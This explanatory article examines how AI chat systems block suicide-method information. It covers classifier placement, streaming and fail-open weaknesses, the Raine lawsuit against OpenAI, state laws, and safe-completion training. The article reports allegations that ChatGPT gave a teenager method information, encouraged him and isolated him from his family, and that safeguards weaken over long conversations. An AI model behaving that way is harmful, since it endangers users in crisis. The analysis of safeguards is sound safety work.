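# Blocking suicide-method information in AI chat systems, and testing that the block holds in long conversations

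## What is blocked and where a block can sit

AI chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject. Some of their users are thinking about suicide, and some ask how to end their lives. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that millions of people worldwide, and up to one in eight adolescents in the United States, turn to chatbots for mental health support. Families have alleged that chatbots contributed to relatives' suicides, and these cases have led to demands for a block on suicide-method information that nothing said in a conversation can switch off. A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the US, contact Samaritans in the UK, or find a helpline elsewhere through findahelpline.com.

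### Method information, feelings and referral

Method information means details that would help someone carry out suicide or self-harm. It does not include talk about suicidal feelings, as when people describe their own state of mind, worry about a friend, or grieve, and it does not include referrals to a helpline or a doctor. A reply can give a helpline number and still contain method information, or it can leave out method information without offering comfort or a number. A hard block is a check outside the main model that stops method information from reaching the user and that nothing said in the conversation can switch off. The block does not determine whether people may talk about despair or whether they get a helpline number.

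The labels that companies use for "self-harm content" often blur this distinction. OpenAI offers outside developers a moderation model that scores text separately for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, so a developer could block instructions and let an admission of despair through, though the instructions label also covers encouragement. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a single self-harm category with four levels of severity. The definition in *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, covers instructions, enabling and encouraging suicide, and eating disorders. A claim that a "self-harm filter" works may therefore cover much more than method information. The protocol published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, deals separately with preventing content that facilitates suicide, detecting distress and referring people to crisis services.

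### The path of a message

Suppose someone has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a terrible month and now asks for suicide-method information. Several pieces of software handle that message, including the main model, which is the large language model that writes the replies.

The company behind the product supplies a system prompt, a set of instructions that the main model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic uses it to give Claude guidance on sensitive conversations. The company can also change it during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions automatically when a monitoring system detects likely misuse. Users normally cannot edit a system prompt, but it is only text, and the main model may follow it badly.

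The system prompt is part of the context, which is everything the main model reads before it writes its next reply, including the user's earlier messages and its own earlier answers. Context changes what a message means, so "I can't do this any more" is more worrying from a friend who has been crying all evening than from a colleague struggling with a spreadsheet. The user writes a large part of the context, which causes much of the dispute. A long conversation may make it obvious that the user is in danger, but it may also draw the model away from its instructions. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly, and found this a harder test because a model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it.

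An input check can screen each new message before it reaches the main model. The check is usually a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores a message or reply for a kind of content, as an email spam filter does. On Microsoft's service, a prompt that scores at or above the chosen severity produces an error, and the main model writes nothing. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a similar arrangement, in which the user sees a rejection notice instead of an answer. Input checks differ in how much of the conversation they cover. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from 2024, the service looked for self-harm only in the latest user message, so earlier messages did not affect the score.

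Many input checks detect risk without blocking anything. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines Ash, a mental health chatbot with a risk classifier that runs independently of the main model. A fast first stage flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then removes false positives. If the risk is confirmed, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and the conversation continues. The classifier has no access to the main model's replies, so it could not stop method information from appearing in one.

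An input check has a more general weakness as a hard block because it scores the question, while method information is in the answer. An alarming question may get a careful and harmless reply. *Safe responses matter* (2026) proposes checking the output because input checks block too many requests that the model would have handled safely.

A block can also sit in the main model itself, as a trained refusal, which is the model's learned habit of declining a request. Unlike a hard block, it relies on the model's discretion. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. OpenAI has since added safe completion, a training method that teaches the model to give whatever part of an answer is safe instead of refusing outright. The company trains these habits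 before release, but the context of a conversation affects them with every message, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they can weaken in long conversations.

The finished reply can then pass through an output check. This is the natural place for a hard block because only there does a classifier examine the exact text that would reach the user. OpenAI's classifiers automatically block replies that go against the main model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in. If the classifier sees only the reply, the user can influence it only through what the main model writes. Some designs also show the classifier the conversation so that it can judge the reply better, but this gives the user a more direct way to influence it.

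Blocking also depends on when the check runs, because chat systems usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. *SalamahBench* distinguishes classifiers that score a whole reply from those that score it piece by piece as it appears. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until the check is finished, which causes a delay. In the faster mode, the service shows text immediately and checks it in the background, so harmful material may appear before the service cuts off the rest. OpenAI's moderation tool returns scores for a streamed reply only once the reply is complete, so if a developer streams text straight to the user, those scores can identify harmful text only after it has appeared.

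Some designs fall in between. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes one in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to resume. NeuralTrust mentions cyber and biological hazards but not self-harm.

The last place is the screen, where the product can add content that the main model didn't write. Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide. Other products notify a parent. These measures can work or fail independently of a block. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. That is a serious finding about alerts, but it doesn't show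 whether the same accounts would have received method information.

System-level safeguards are the protections around the main model. Published tests often leave them out. For example, OpenAI ran the content tests in a 2026 system card (its safety report on a new model) without these safeguards to measure the model's own behaviour. A bad score on such a test shows that the model's trained refusal is weak, but the finished product might still have blocked the reply.

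### Who can switch it off, and what happens when it breaks

Even when nothing in a conversation can turn a block off, the app's developer may be able to. Microsoft lets developers choose how severe self-harm content must be before its filter acts, and lets approved customers turn the filter off. Meta supplies a safety classifier called Llama Guard with its models, but as Saltz and Leibowicz note, developers decide whether to use it. Someone using an app built on one of these models generally cannot tell what its developer chose.

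A fail-safe system withholds the answer when there is a fault or doubt, just as a lift's brakes clamp when the power fails. Microsoft's content filter does the opposite by default. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", and the reply carries an error message that Microsoft advises developers to look for. OpenAI's moderation tool can also return an error instead of a score. Its sample code halts when this happens, but the developer has to include that step. Microsoft's default may reflect the fact that, for most uses of a language model, an unfiltered answer is probably better than no answer, but it is hard to defend for a block on method information.

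*Safe responses matter* describes a design in which several classifiers examine the main model's internal states. The system releases a reply only if more than half of the classifiers vote that it is safe, so a tie keeps the reply hidden.

### A fixed rule with a statistical trigger

A list of forbidden words built into the program would be a poor way to block suicide-method information, although people who want a hard block often ask for "hard-coded" refusals, which suggests such a list. People can word the same request in too many ways, including in slang and in other languages, for any list to cover them all. The listed words would also appear in helpline leaflets, in novels, and in a psychiatrist's note that a patient denies any suicidal thoughts.

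Engineers write a fixed rule and leave its trigger to a classifier. The rule might be to withhold a reply if its score *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. Ordinary program code applies this rule every time, and no plea or cover story changes it. The score, however, is an estimate, and what the classifier reacts to depends on the examples it learned from. The self-harm detector in *OneShield* (2025), a guardrail system, was trained on logs of exchanges with language models and on posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people write about suicidal feelings. A detector trained on this data probably responds to despair at least as readily as to method information, so using it as a hard block would withhold replies from many people who had not asked for any details about methods.

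A check can make two kinds of error: a miss, when method information gets through, and a false alarm, when harmless content is blocked. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and when method information is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million replies contain method information, and that the classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It misses five replies and blocks about a thousand harmless ones, so roughly ten out of every eleven blocks are mistakes.

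Classifiers miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. OpenAI has found that its block sometimes misses content it should catch, usually because the classifier underestimates how severe the content is, and in 2025 the company was adjusting its thresholds in response. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores for the moderation model that the company offers to others. The measure combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to a category) with recall (the share of texts in the category that the model flags) across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The model scored 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, the category closest to method information. Instructions may have scored lower because they were rarer in the test data, since this measure tends to fall for rare categories.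 The figures also date from the model's release in September 2024, and ChatGPT's own block may use a different classifier. Even so, 0.673 is well below what people would expect from a block described as "hard-coded".

A block can therefore make mistakes even if users cannot argue their way past it. The claim that the conversation cannot switch it off is about the rule, and the claim that it never lets method information through is about the trigger, so each needs separate evidence.

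### Three positions

The Raine family has demanded a hard block in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Supporters of a hard block want a check outside the main model to withhold method information every time, whatever the user has said. Others think the main model should judge each request in context, by who seems to be asking and why, since users' intentions are, as Anthropic puts it, "often genuinely ambiguous". A third group wants the system to refuse the details but keep the person talking, because, as Saltz and Leibowicz argue, cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful.

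These positions overlap more than the debate between their supporters suggests. An output check could remove the method details from a reply and let the main model continue the conversation, which would give the first and last groups much of what they want. The harder disagreements are partly about engineering: whether a separate check stays consistent over hundreds of messages, whether it can recognise danger without seeing the conversation that would reveal it, and how much any test can establish about rare failures. They are also about people, because setting a sensible threshold requires some view of how many lives withholding method information saves and how a false alarm affects the user.

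## The case for a block that no conversation can change

The best-known demand for a hard block comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their claims about those conversations are allegations, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In their lawsuit, they go beyond a general call for firmer safeguards and make specific requests that a court could grant.

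### The Raine case and its demands

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for help with schoolwork. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which his family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, he started confiding in it about anxiety and loss that autumn, and by January 2025 it was giving him information about suicide methods. The family alleges that this continued for months, that ChatGPT drew him away from his relatives, and that it kept talking with him after he shared evidence that he had hurt himself. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

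Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. On 22 October they amended the complaint to allege as well that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on suicide. *News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the family's side, describes the amendment as a change from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

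The Raines want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to build "hard-coded refusals" that "cannot be circumvented" for questions about suicide and self-harm methods. Under the order, ChatGPT would also have to end a conversation automatically when such methods came up, and an independent monitor would audit OpenAI's compliance every quarter. The family also wants age verification, parental consent for minors, reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and warnings about psychological dependency.

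A court could grant some of these requests without the others. Automatically ending a conversation goes further than a hard block, which can let the conversation continue, and critics object that cutting someone off may do harm. The family's lawyers are also inconsistent about the trigger, which is discussion of methods in their final list of demands but "self-harm content" earlier in the same document. The broader term could include a teenager admitting he had hurt himself.

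The main demand is also slightly misworded. It covers "inquiries", so read literally, it would require OpenAI to refuse certain questions, whereas an output check could also catch method information in the reply to an innocent question.

### Why the conversation should not matter

The argument starts from the fact that death is irreversible. Someone the system wrongly refuses can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or come back the next day. If the system wrongly answers someone who is about to attempt suicide, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. On this view, a company should accept many wrong refusals to prevent one such answer.

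ChatGPT has so many users that even a very rare failure could affect real people. In a September 2025 interview that the family's lawyers cite, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. That was a rough guess, and it does not show how many of them asked about methods or received an answer.

Irreversibility alone would justify a cautious system, but that system could still take the conversation into account. The case for ignoring the conversation depends on who has long conversations. According to *News Alert*, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, 17% of which did. If those figures are right, the number containing such language rose from about one a day or fewer to about fifty. The complaint puts his average use at 3.7 hours a day by March. His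 ChatGPT account also had a memory feature, on by default, that carried personal details between conversations, so a new chat did not necessarily start without them.

These records cover one teenager and were compiled by his family's lawyers, so they cannot show that people at risk generally talk to chatbots for longer than others do. But someone who is isolated and in despair would probably talk more than someone who wants a recipe. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If both are true, the safeguards are less reliable for people at risk, who need them most, than for other users.

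The Raines' lawyers also cite OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5% in tests with several turns. The lawyers attribute the drop to the length of the conversations. The two tests may have differed in other ways, including how hard the questions were, so length may not explain the whole gap. The gap still shows that a perfect score on single questions is weak evidence of how a model behaves over several turns.

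A hard block also doesn't depend on judging the user's intent. According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules required the model to "assume best intentions" and did not let it ask users to clarify what they meant. The lawyers argue that this made the task impossible, because the model had to refuse suicidal requests without finding out which requests were suicidal. A hard block withholds the same details from a novelist, a worried friend and a person in danger, so the person in danger gains nothing by posing as one of the others. Supporters of a hard block think this justifies withholding the details from the novelist and the friend.

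The Raines do want OpenAI to use the conversation for some purposes. They allege that the company could have analysed whole conversations for signs of growing distress, and they fault it for failing to act on months of evidence, including an image that its moderation tool allegedly scored at 0% for self-harm risk. If a conversation can make the system stricter but never more permissive, this is consistent with their demand for refusals that ignore what the user says. Signs of distress could trigger a helpline message or an alert to a parent, but no explanation, however convincing, would release method information. The family's lawyers do not say this explicitly, but it is the most sensible reading of their demands.

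In an open letter of 17 September 2025, which the complaint cites, some clinicians asked for a similarly automatic response to any expression of suicidal thoughts. They recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell the user that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support the user needs, and that the user should contact someone they trust or call 988. This rule would refer users to help but would not block method information.

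### The comparison with copyright

The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI could have blocked method information because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, film scripts and whole books. They write that OpenAI chose not to use the same technology for suicide and self-harm. The comparison has a legal purpose as well as a moral one, because in California, whether a product's design is defective can depend partly on whether a safer design was feasible. An existing block in the same product would be good evidence that it was.

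But the copyright refusal may not be a hard block. In one of the lawyers' examples, ChatGPT declines, in its ordinary conversational voice, to supply the full text of a book about OpenAI. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's explanation, at a June 2025 hearing in a copyright case, that its models learn during "post-training" to stop when an answer would be harmful. Post-training is the stage at which a company shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text, so a refusal learned then is a trained refusal. OpenAI also referred at the hearing to "a number of safety mitigations", including some that block the reproduction of copyrighted material. Some of these may be separate checks, but the family's lawyers do not establish that.

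It is also unclear how firm the copyright refusal is. In October 2025 a federal judge, Sidney Stein, let authors proceed with claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyright. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two outputs about novels by George R. R. Martin. Stein did not decide that OpenAI had infringed, and a safeguard against copying out a novel might not be meant to stop text that is merely about it. Even so, the Raines use copyright as their model of reliable blocking, and other people are suing OpenAI for not blocking enough in that category.

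Copied lyrics are also easier to detect than suicide-method information. A program can compare a reply with a stored copy of a song and count the matching words, so the rule can be nearly mechanical. Method information can appear in any wording or language, so a classifier has to judge what the text means, and it will make mistakes. OpenAI could have a very reliable block on copied lyrics and still be unable to build an equally reliable one for suicide methods.

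The output classifiers that OpenAI was describing by August 2025 are better evidence that such a block is feasible. They weaken the allegation that OpenAI chose not to use its blocking technology for self-harm, at least if they were already running while Adam was using ChatGPT. They also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that checking outputs is impractical. The dispute then becomes about how much such a check misses, where the company sets the threshold, and whether anyone outside the company can verify either.

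### The alleged changes of policy

The amended complaint mainly adds a history of OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. From July 2022, the company's guidelines called for refusing requests for inappropriate content, which included self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the new rules, the model was to give people with mental health problems a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable, and was not to "change or quit the conversation".

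The family alleges that OpenAI's 12 February 2025 revision of the Model Spec took suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and moved them to a section about taking "extra care in risky situations". In the family's view, OpenAI made both changes to keep users talking, at the expense of users' safety.

The passages that the lawyers quote clearly support only a narrower claim, that the 2024 rules changed how ChatGPT should respond when people talked about their feelings. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The lawyers treat this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a user who admits to feeling suicidal is not obviously promoting or depicting anything. The later rules still prohibited help with self-harm. By the lawyers' own account, the February 2025 version stated that the model "must not encourage or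 enable self-harm". *News Alert* leaves this out and says the prohibition was downgraded to an instruction to take care.

The family alleges that Adam was already receiving method information by January 2025, so the February revision cannot have started it. The lawyers point out that his use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the revision, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used it more under either set of rules. The May 2024 change is a more plausible cause, since it came before he began using ChatGPT regularly.

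A larger problem is that all these rules were instructions for the main model. Even the strict 2022 version would have worked through trained refusal, so restoring it would not give the Raines refusals that "cannot be circumvented". Their lawyers seem to miss this when they call OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken over many turns a "distraction" from the removal of a "bright-line rule". They add that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. But the weakening is the best reason to want a block outside the model, because restoring the old rule would be enough if a trained refusal held up through months of conversation.

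The history is more useful as support for the audits. If OpenAI did rewrite its rules on suicide twice within about nine months, it could also remove or weaken a hard block that no user had got past. Altman gave the family another reason to worry on 14 October 2025, when he announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had introduced because of mental health concerns. He said the company had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. Unlike engineering, a court order with quarterly audits would constrain such decisions in future.

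### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Silberling (2025) reported in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* that the company argued it should not be held responsible. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over roughly nine months, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safety measures.

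ChatGPT could have referred Adam Raine to help many times and also given him method information. The referrals may even help his family's case. If ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times, it was repeatedly responding to signs of danger, and the family can ask why those signs did not lead to a firmer response.

The point about the terms of use may help OpenAI in court, where responsibility can depend on whether a user misused a product, but it is a weak reply to the demand for a hard block. A contract is unlikely to deter a suicidal 16-year-old, and the Raines are asking for a block because, as OpenAI itself says, their son got past the existing safeguards.

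### Where the litigation stands

Raine is now one of many cases in a joint proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, describes a motion of 14 November 2025 that covered eight cases, two of them involving minors. In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

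The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. If ChatGPT is a product, the families can argue that it was defective without a hard block, however careful OpenAI had been. If it is a service, they would probably have to show that OpenAI was negligent in leaving the block out.

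The newer private lawsuits cover a wider range of harms. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

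As reported, the Habib case is mainly about encouragement. A perfect block on method information would do little about a chatbot that makes death sound noble, because its replies need not contain any practical detail. Ending the conversations automatically or alerting his parents might have made a difference. The Raines allege encouragement as well as method information, so even in their case a hard block would address only part of what they say went wrong.

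State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse ChatGPT of promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide, among other harms, and argue that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

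A claim about deception gives OpenAI a different incentive from the Raines' demand. OpenAI could respond to the claim by building stronger safeguards or by describing its existing ones more modestly. More modest descriptions would be cheaper and would give parents a more accurate idea of the risk, but they would not keep method information from anyone.

### What the law requires

Legislators have so far asked for less than the Raines have. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 (Business and Professions Code, section 22601 onward), took effect on 1 January 2026, after Adam's death. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. That probably includes ChatGPT as some people use it, though a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a general assistant.

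Under the law, an operator may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details online. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for damages and a court order.

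The law therefore requires operators to have a protocol for preventing harmful content, but it does not limit how often the protocol may fail or specify where in the system a block must be. An operator that relied on trained refusal and a helpline message could plausibly argue that it had complied. A court might interpret the duty more strictly after a death, especially if the published protocol had never worked well.

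The law requires little proof of effectiveness. Operators must report the number of crisis referrals each year and describe their protocols, but they need not report how often method information got through. A rising number of referrals could mean that detection had improved, that more users were in distress, or that the chatbot had more users. The law also does not require an equivalent of the quarterly independent audit that the Raines want.

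The law does not separate method information from other content about suicide, so a cautious company might go too far and suppress conversations about suicidal feelings. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts that users express, including by referring users to crisis services. It does not separately require operators to block method information in replies.

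An older criminal law more closely fits the conduct the Raines allege. Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to end their life. Four of the coordinated suits rely on it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and the Raines cite it in their claim of unfair business practices. The difficulty is that the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that "deliberately" can describe a company whose software wrote the replies.

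If the Raines win, a judge may find it hard to turn their main demand, refusals that "cannot be circumvented," into an order. Every classifier misses something, so an order with that wording, taken literally, would put OpenAI in breach at the first miss. A more workable order might require a fail-safe output check, cap the miss rate on tests that the independent monitor designs, and forbid OpenAI to raise the classifier's threshold without telling the court.

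## The case for judging each request in context

A court order like the one the Raines want would apply one rule to everyone who asks about suicide methods. Developers who prefer to rely on the main model's judgement object that people with very different needs may ask in almost the same words. One person may ask because she wants to die. A nurse may want to know what to remove from a patient's home before he leaves hospital, a novelist may want a death in her book to be believable, and a father whose daughter died by suicide may be trying to understand the coroner's report.

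A check whose only input is the reply has to treat all four alike, whereas the main model can use the rest of the conversation. If the father has been writing about the funeral for twenty minutes, the model can explain a term in the report and ask how he is coping.

Context can also make the model more careful. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user mentions a lost job and unpaid rent, then asks an ordinary shopping question. The model is supposed to respond to the possible danger instead of naming a shop. The question and its obvious answer are both harmless on their own, so a rule based only on their content would probably fail to protect this user.

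The obvious objection is that a model cannot verify what users tell it, and someone in danger can claim to be a nurse. OpenAI accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", and gives this as one reason for writing explicit rules.

Developers can answer that most people with a good reason for asking do not need method information. The novelist needs a convincing scene, and the father needs an explanation. The nurse is the hardest case, because a list of things to remove from a home also reveals possible methods, but she can probably get that list from her hospital.

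### OpenAI's rule on self-harm

OpenAI sets some limits on the model's judgement. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec keeps the rule that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and gives it the highest of five levels of authority, called "root". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that nothing in a conversation can override a root rule, including OpenAI's own system messages and instructions from an app's developer or a user. The guidance on supportive conversation has a lower rank, so a user can ask for a different style of support, but no request is supposed to get the model to enable self-harm.

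As written, this is close to what the Raines are asking for, but it still relies on trained refusal. OpenAI also describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. The word "enable" leaves room for judgement too. Explaining a coroner's report to a grieving father may not enable anything, but the same explanation could help someone in danger carry out a plan.

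Fiction also tests the rule. According to OpenAI's *teen safety freedom and privacy*, the model "by default" should not give suicide instructions, but should help an adult who is writing a story that depicts a suicide. "By default" could suggest that a story is enough to unlock instructions, which would contradict the root rule. The two statements are compatible only if the model helps with the story but leaves out any detail that would work in real life.

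### How safe completion works

Safe completion is OpenAI's method for teaching a model to give partial help of this kind. Older safety training taught models to either answer a request or refuse it, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two questions about fireworks that asked for the same technical information. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full but flatly refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. Safe completion shifts the emphasis from the request to the safety of the reply. OpenAI made it the Model Spec's standard style of refusal in September 2025.

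In the first of two training stages, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the written policy for that kind of content, and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. The new model learns to choose among a full answer, general guidance without usable detail, and a polite refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

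The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and receives a reward for each. One automated grader gives the reply a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's wellbeing and goals. The reward is the product of the two scores:

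*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a character dies by suicide, with accurate details of how he does it. A model that has learned only to answer or refuse will either write the whole scene, details included, or decline to help. Safe completion allows a reply between these two. The model could begin the scene when the man's daughter hears the phone ring, follow her drive home, and add a short note explaining why it has left out the method. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

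| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene with method details | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Scene without the method | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Scene with a slight hint of the method | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The first three rows show why the training discourages both dangerous answers and bare refusals. The fourth shows a flaw in multiplying the scores, which lets a model trade a little safety for more helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy. OpenAI could prevent that trade in answers about suicide by having the grader score any method detail as a severe violation, though this would still be a trained habit and not a hard block.

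Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 requests drawn from real use of ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so better evidence comes from a comparison of two smaller models intended to differ only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about wrongdoing.

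Human reviewers also compared the controlled pair on requests about wrongdoing. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The clearest benefit of the training itself was therefore greater helpfulness, which matters more to the nurse and the novelist than to the person in danger.

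These results come from requests about wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private information, not suicide. The approach may still carry over, because the test in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is close to the definition of method information. But under the same policy the model must disengage from a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, whereas under the Model Spec it must never quit a conversation about mental health. OpenAI therefore cannot reuse its training on wrongdoing unchanged for conversations about suicide.

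Safe completion also gives supporters of a hard block part of what they want. If the model withholds dangerous details however innocent the request seems, the novelist faces the same limit as everyone else, and context mainly affects the rest of the reply, such as whether it offers a scene, an explanation or urgent help. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later research proposal, separates the two more explicitly. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but it changes the reply to explain the refusal and offer something constructive.

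### Claude's training and the crisis banner

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude how to respond to people who mention suicide. It chooses which replies to reward based on people's feedback and its own view of what Claude's character should be, with advice from in-house experts. The system prompt adds guidance on sensitive conversations. In single-message tests, recent Claude models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests about subjects such as suicide prevention research. This suggests that a model can recognise a legitimate request when its purpose is clear.

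The third part is the classifier that triggers a crisis banner on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes the banner to "a separate detection system", not to Claude. The banner can offer local helplines selected by the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine, or a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. A safety plan is a short guide that people write for themselves, covering their warning signs, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours without affecting their account.

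The banner shows helplines but does not block the reply. If Claude's answer contained method information and no other safeguard blocked it, the user would receive both that information and the helplines.

The banner's purpose also allows its classifier to be more sensitive. An unnecessary banner takes a moment of the user's attention, and Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Because the classifier also reacts to fiction, using it unchanged as a hard block would probably withhold the novelist's scene even if the scene left out the method.

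### Users who may be under 18

Age is one kind of context that OpenAI uses to make ChatGPT stricter. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts the safety of users aged 13 to 17 first, even when it conflicts with other goals. ChatGPT is supposed to steer teenagers at risk towards parents or other trusted adults, and to refuse to help them conceal harm. It also limits teenagers' exposure to depictions of self-harm. A 16-year-old who asked for the novelist's scene might therefore get less than an adult would, although neither should receive method information.

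Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed teenage users in a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents who link their accounts can receive notifications in some high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company applies the stricter rules for teenagers through both the model's training and system-level safeguards that limit what they see.

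All of this depends on estimating the user's age. Some teenagers state their age when they sign up. For others, ChatGPT uses a prediction model, described in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), that considers the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, and patterns of use. If the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage rules, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

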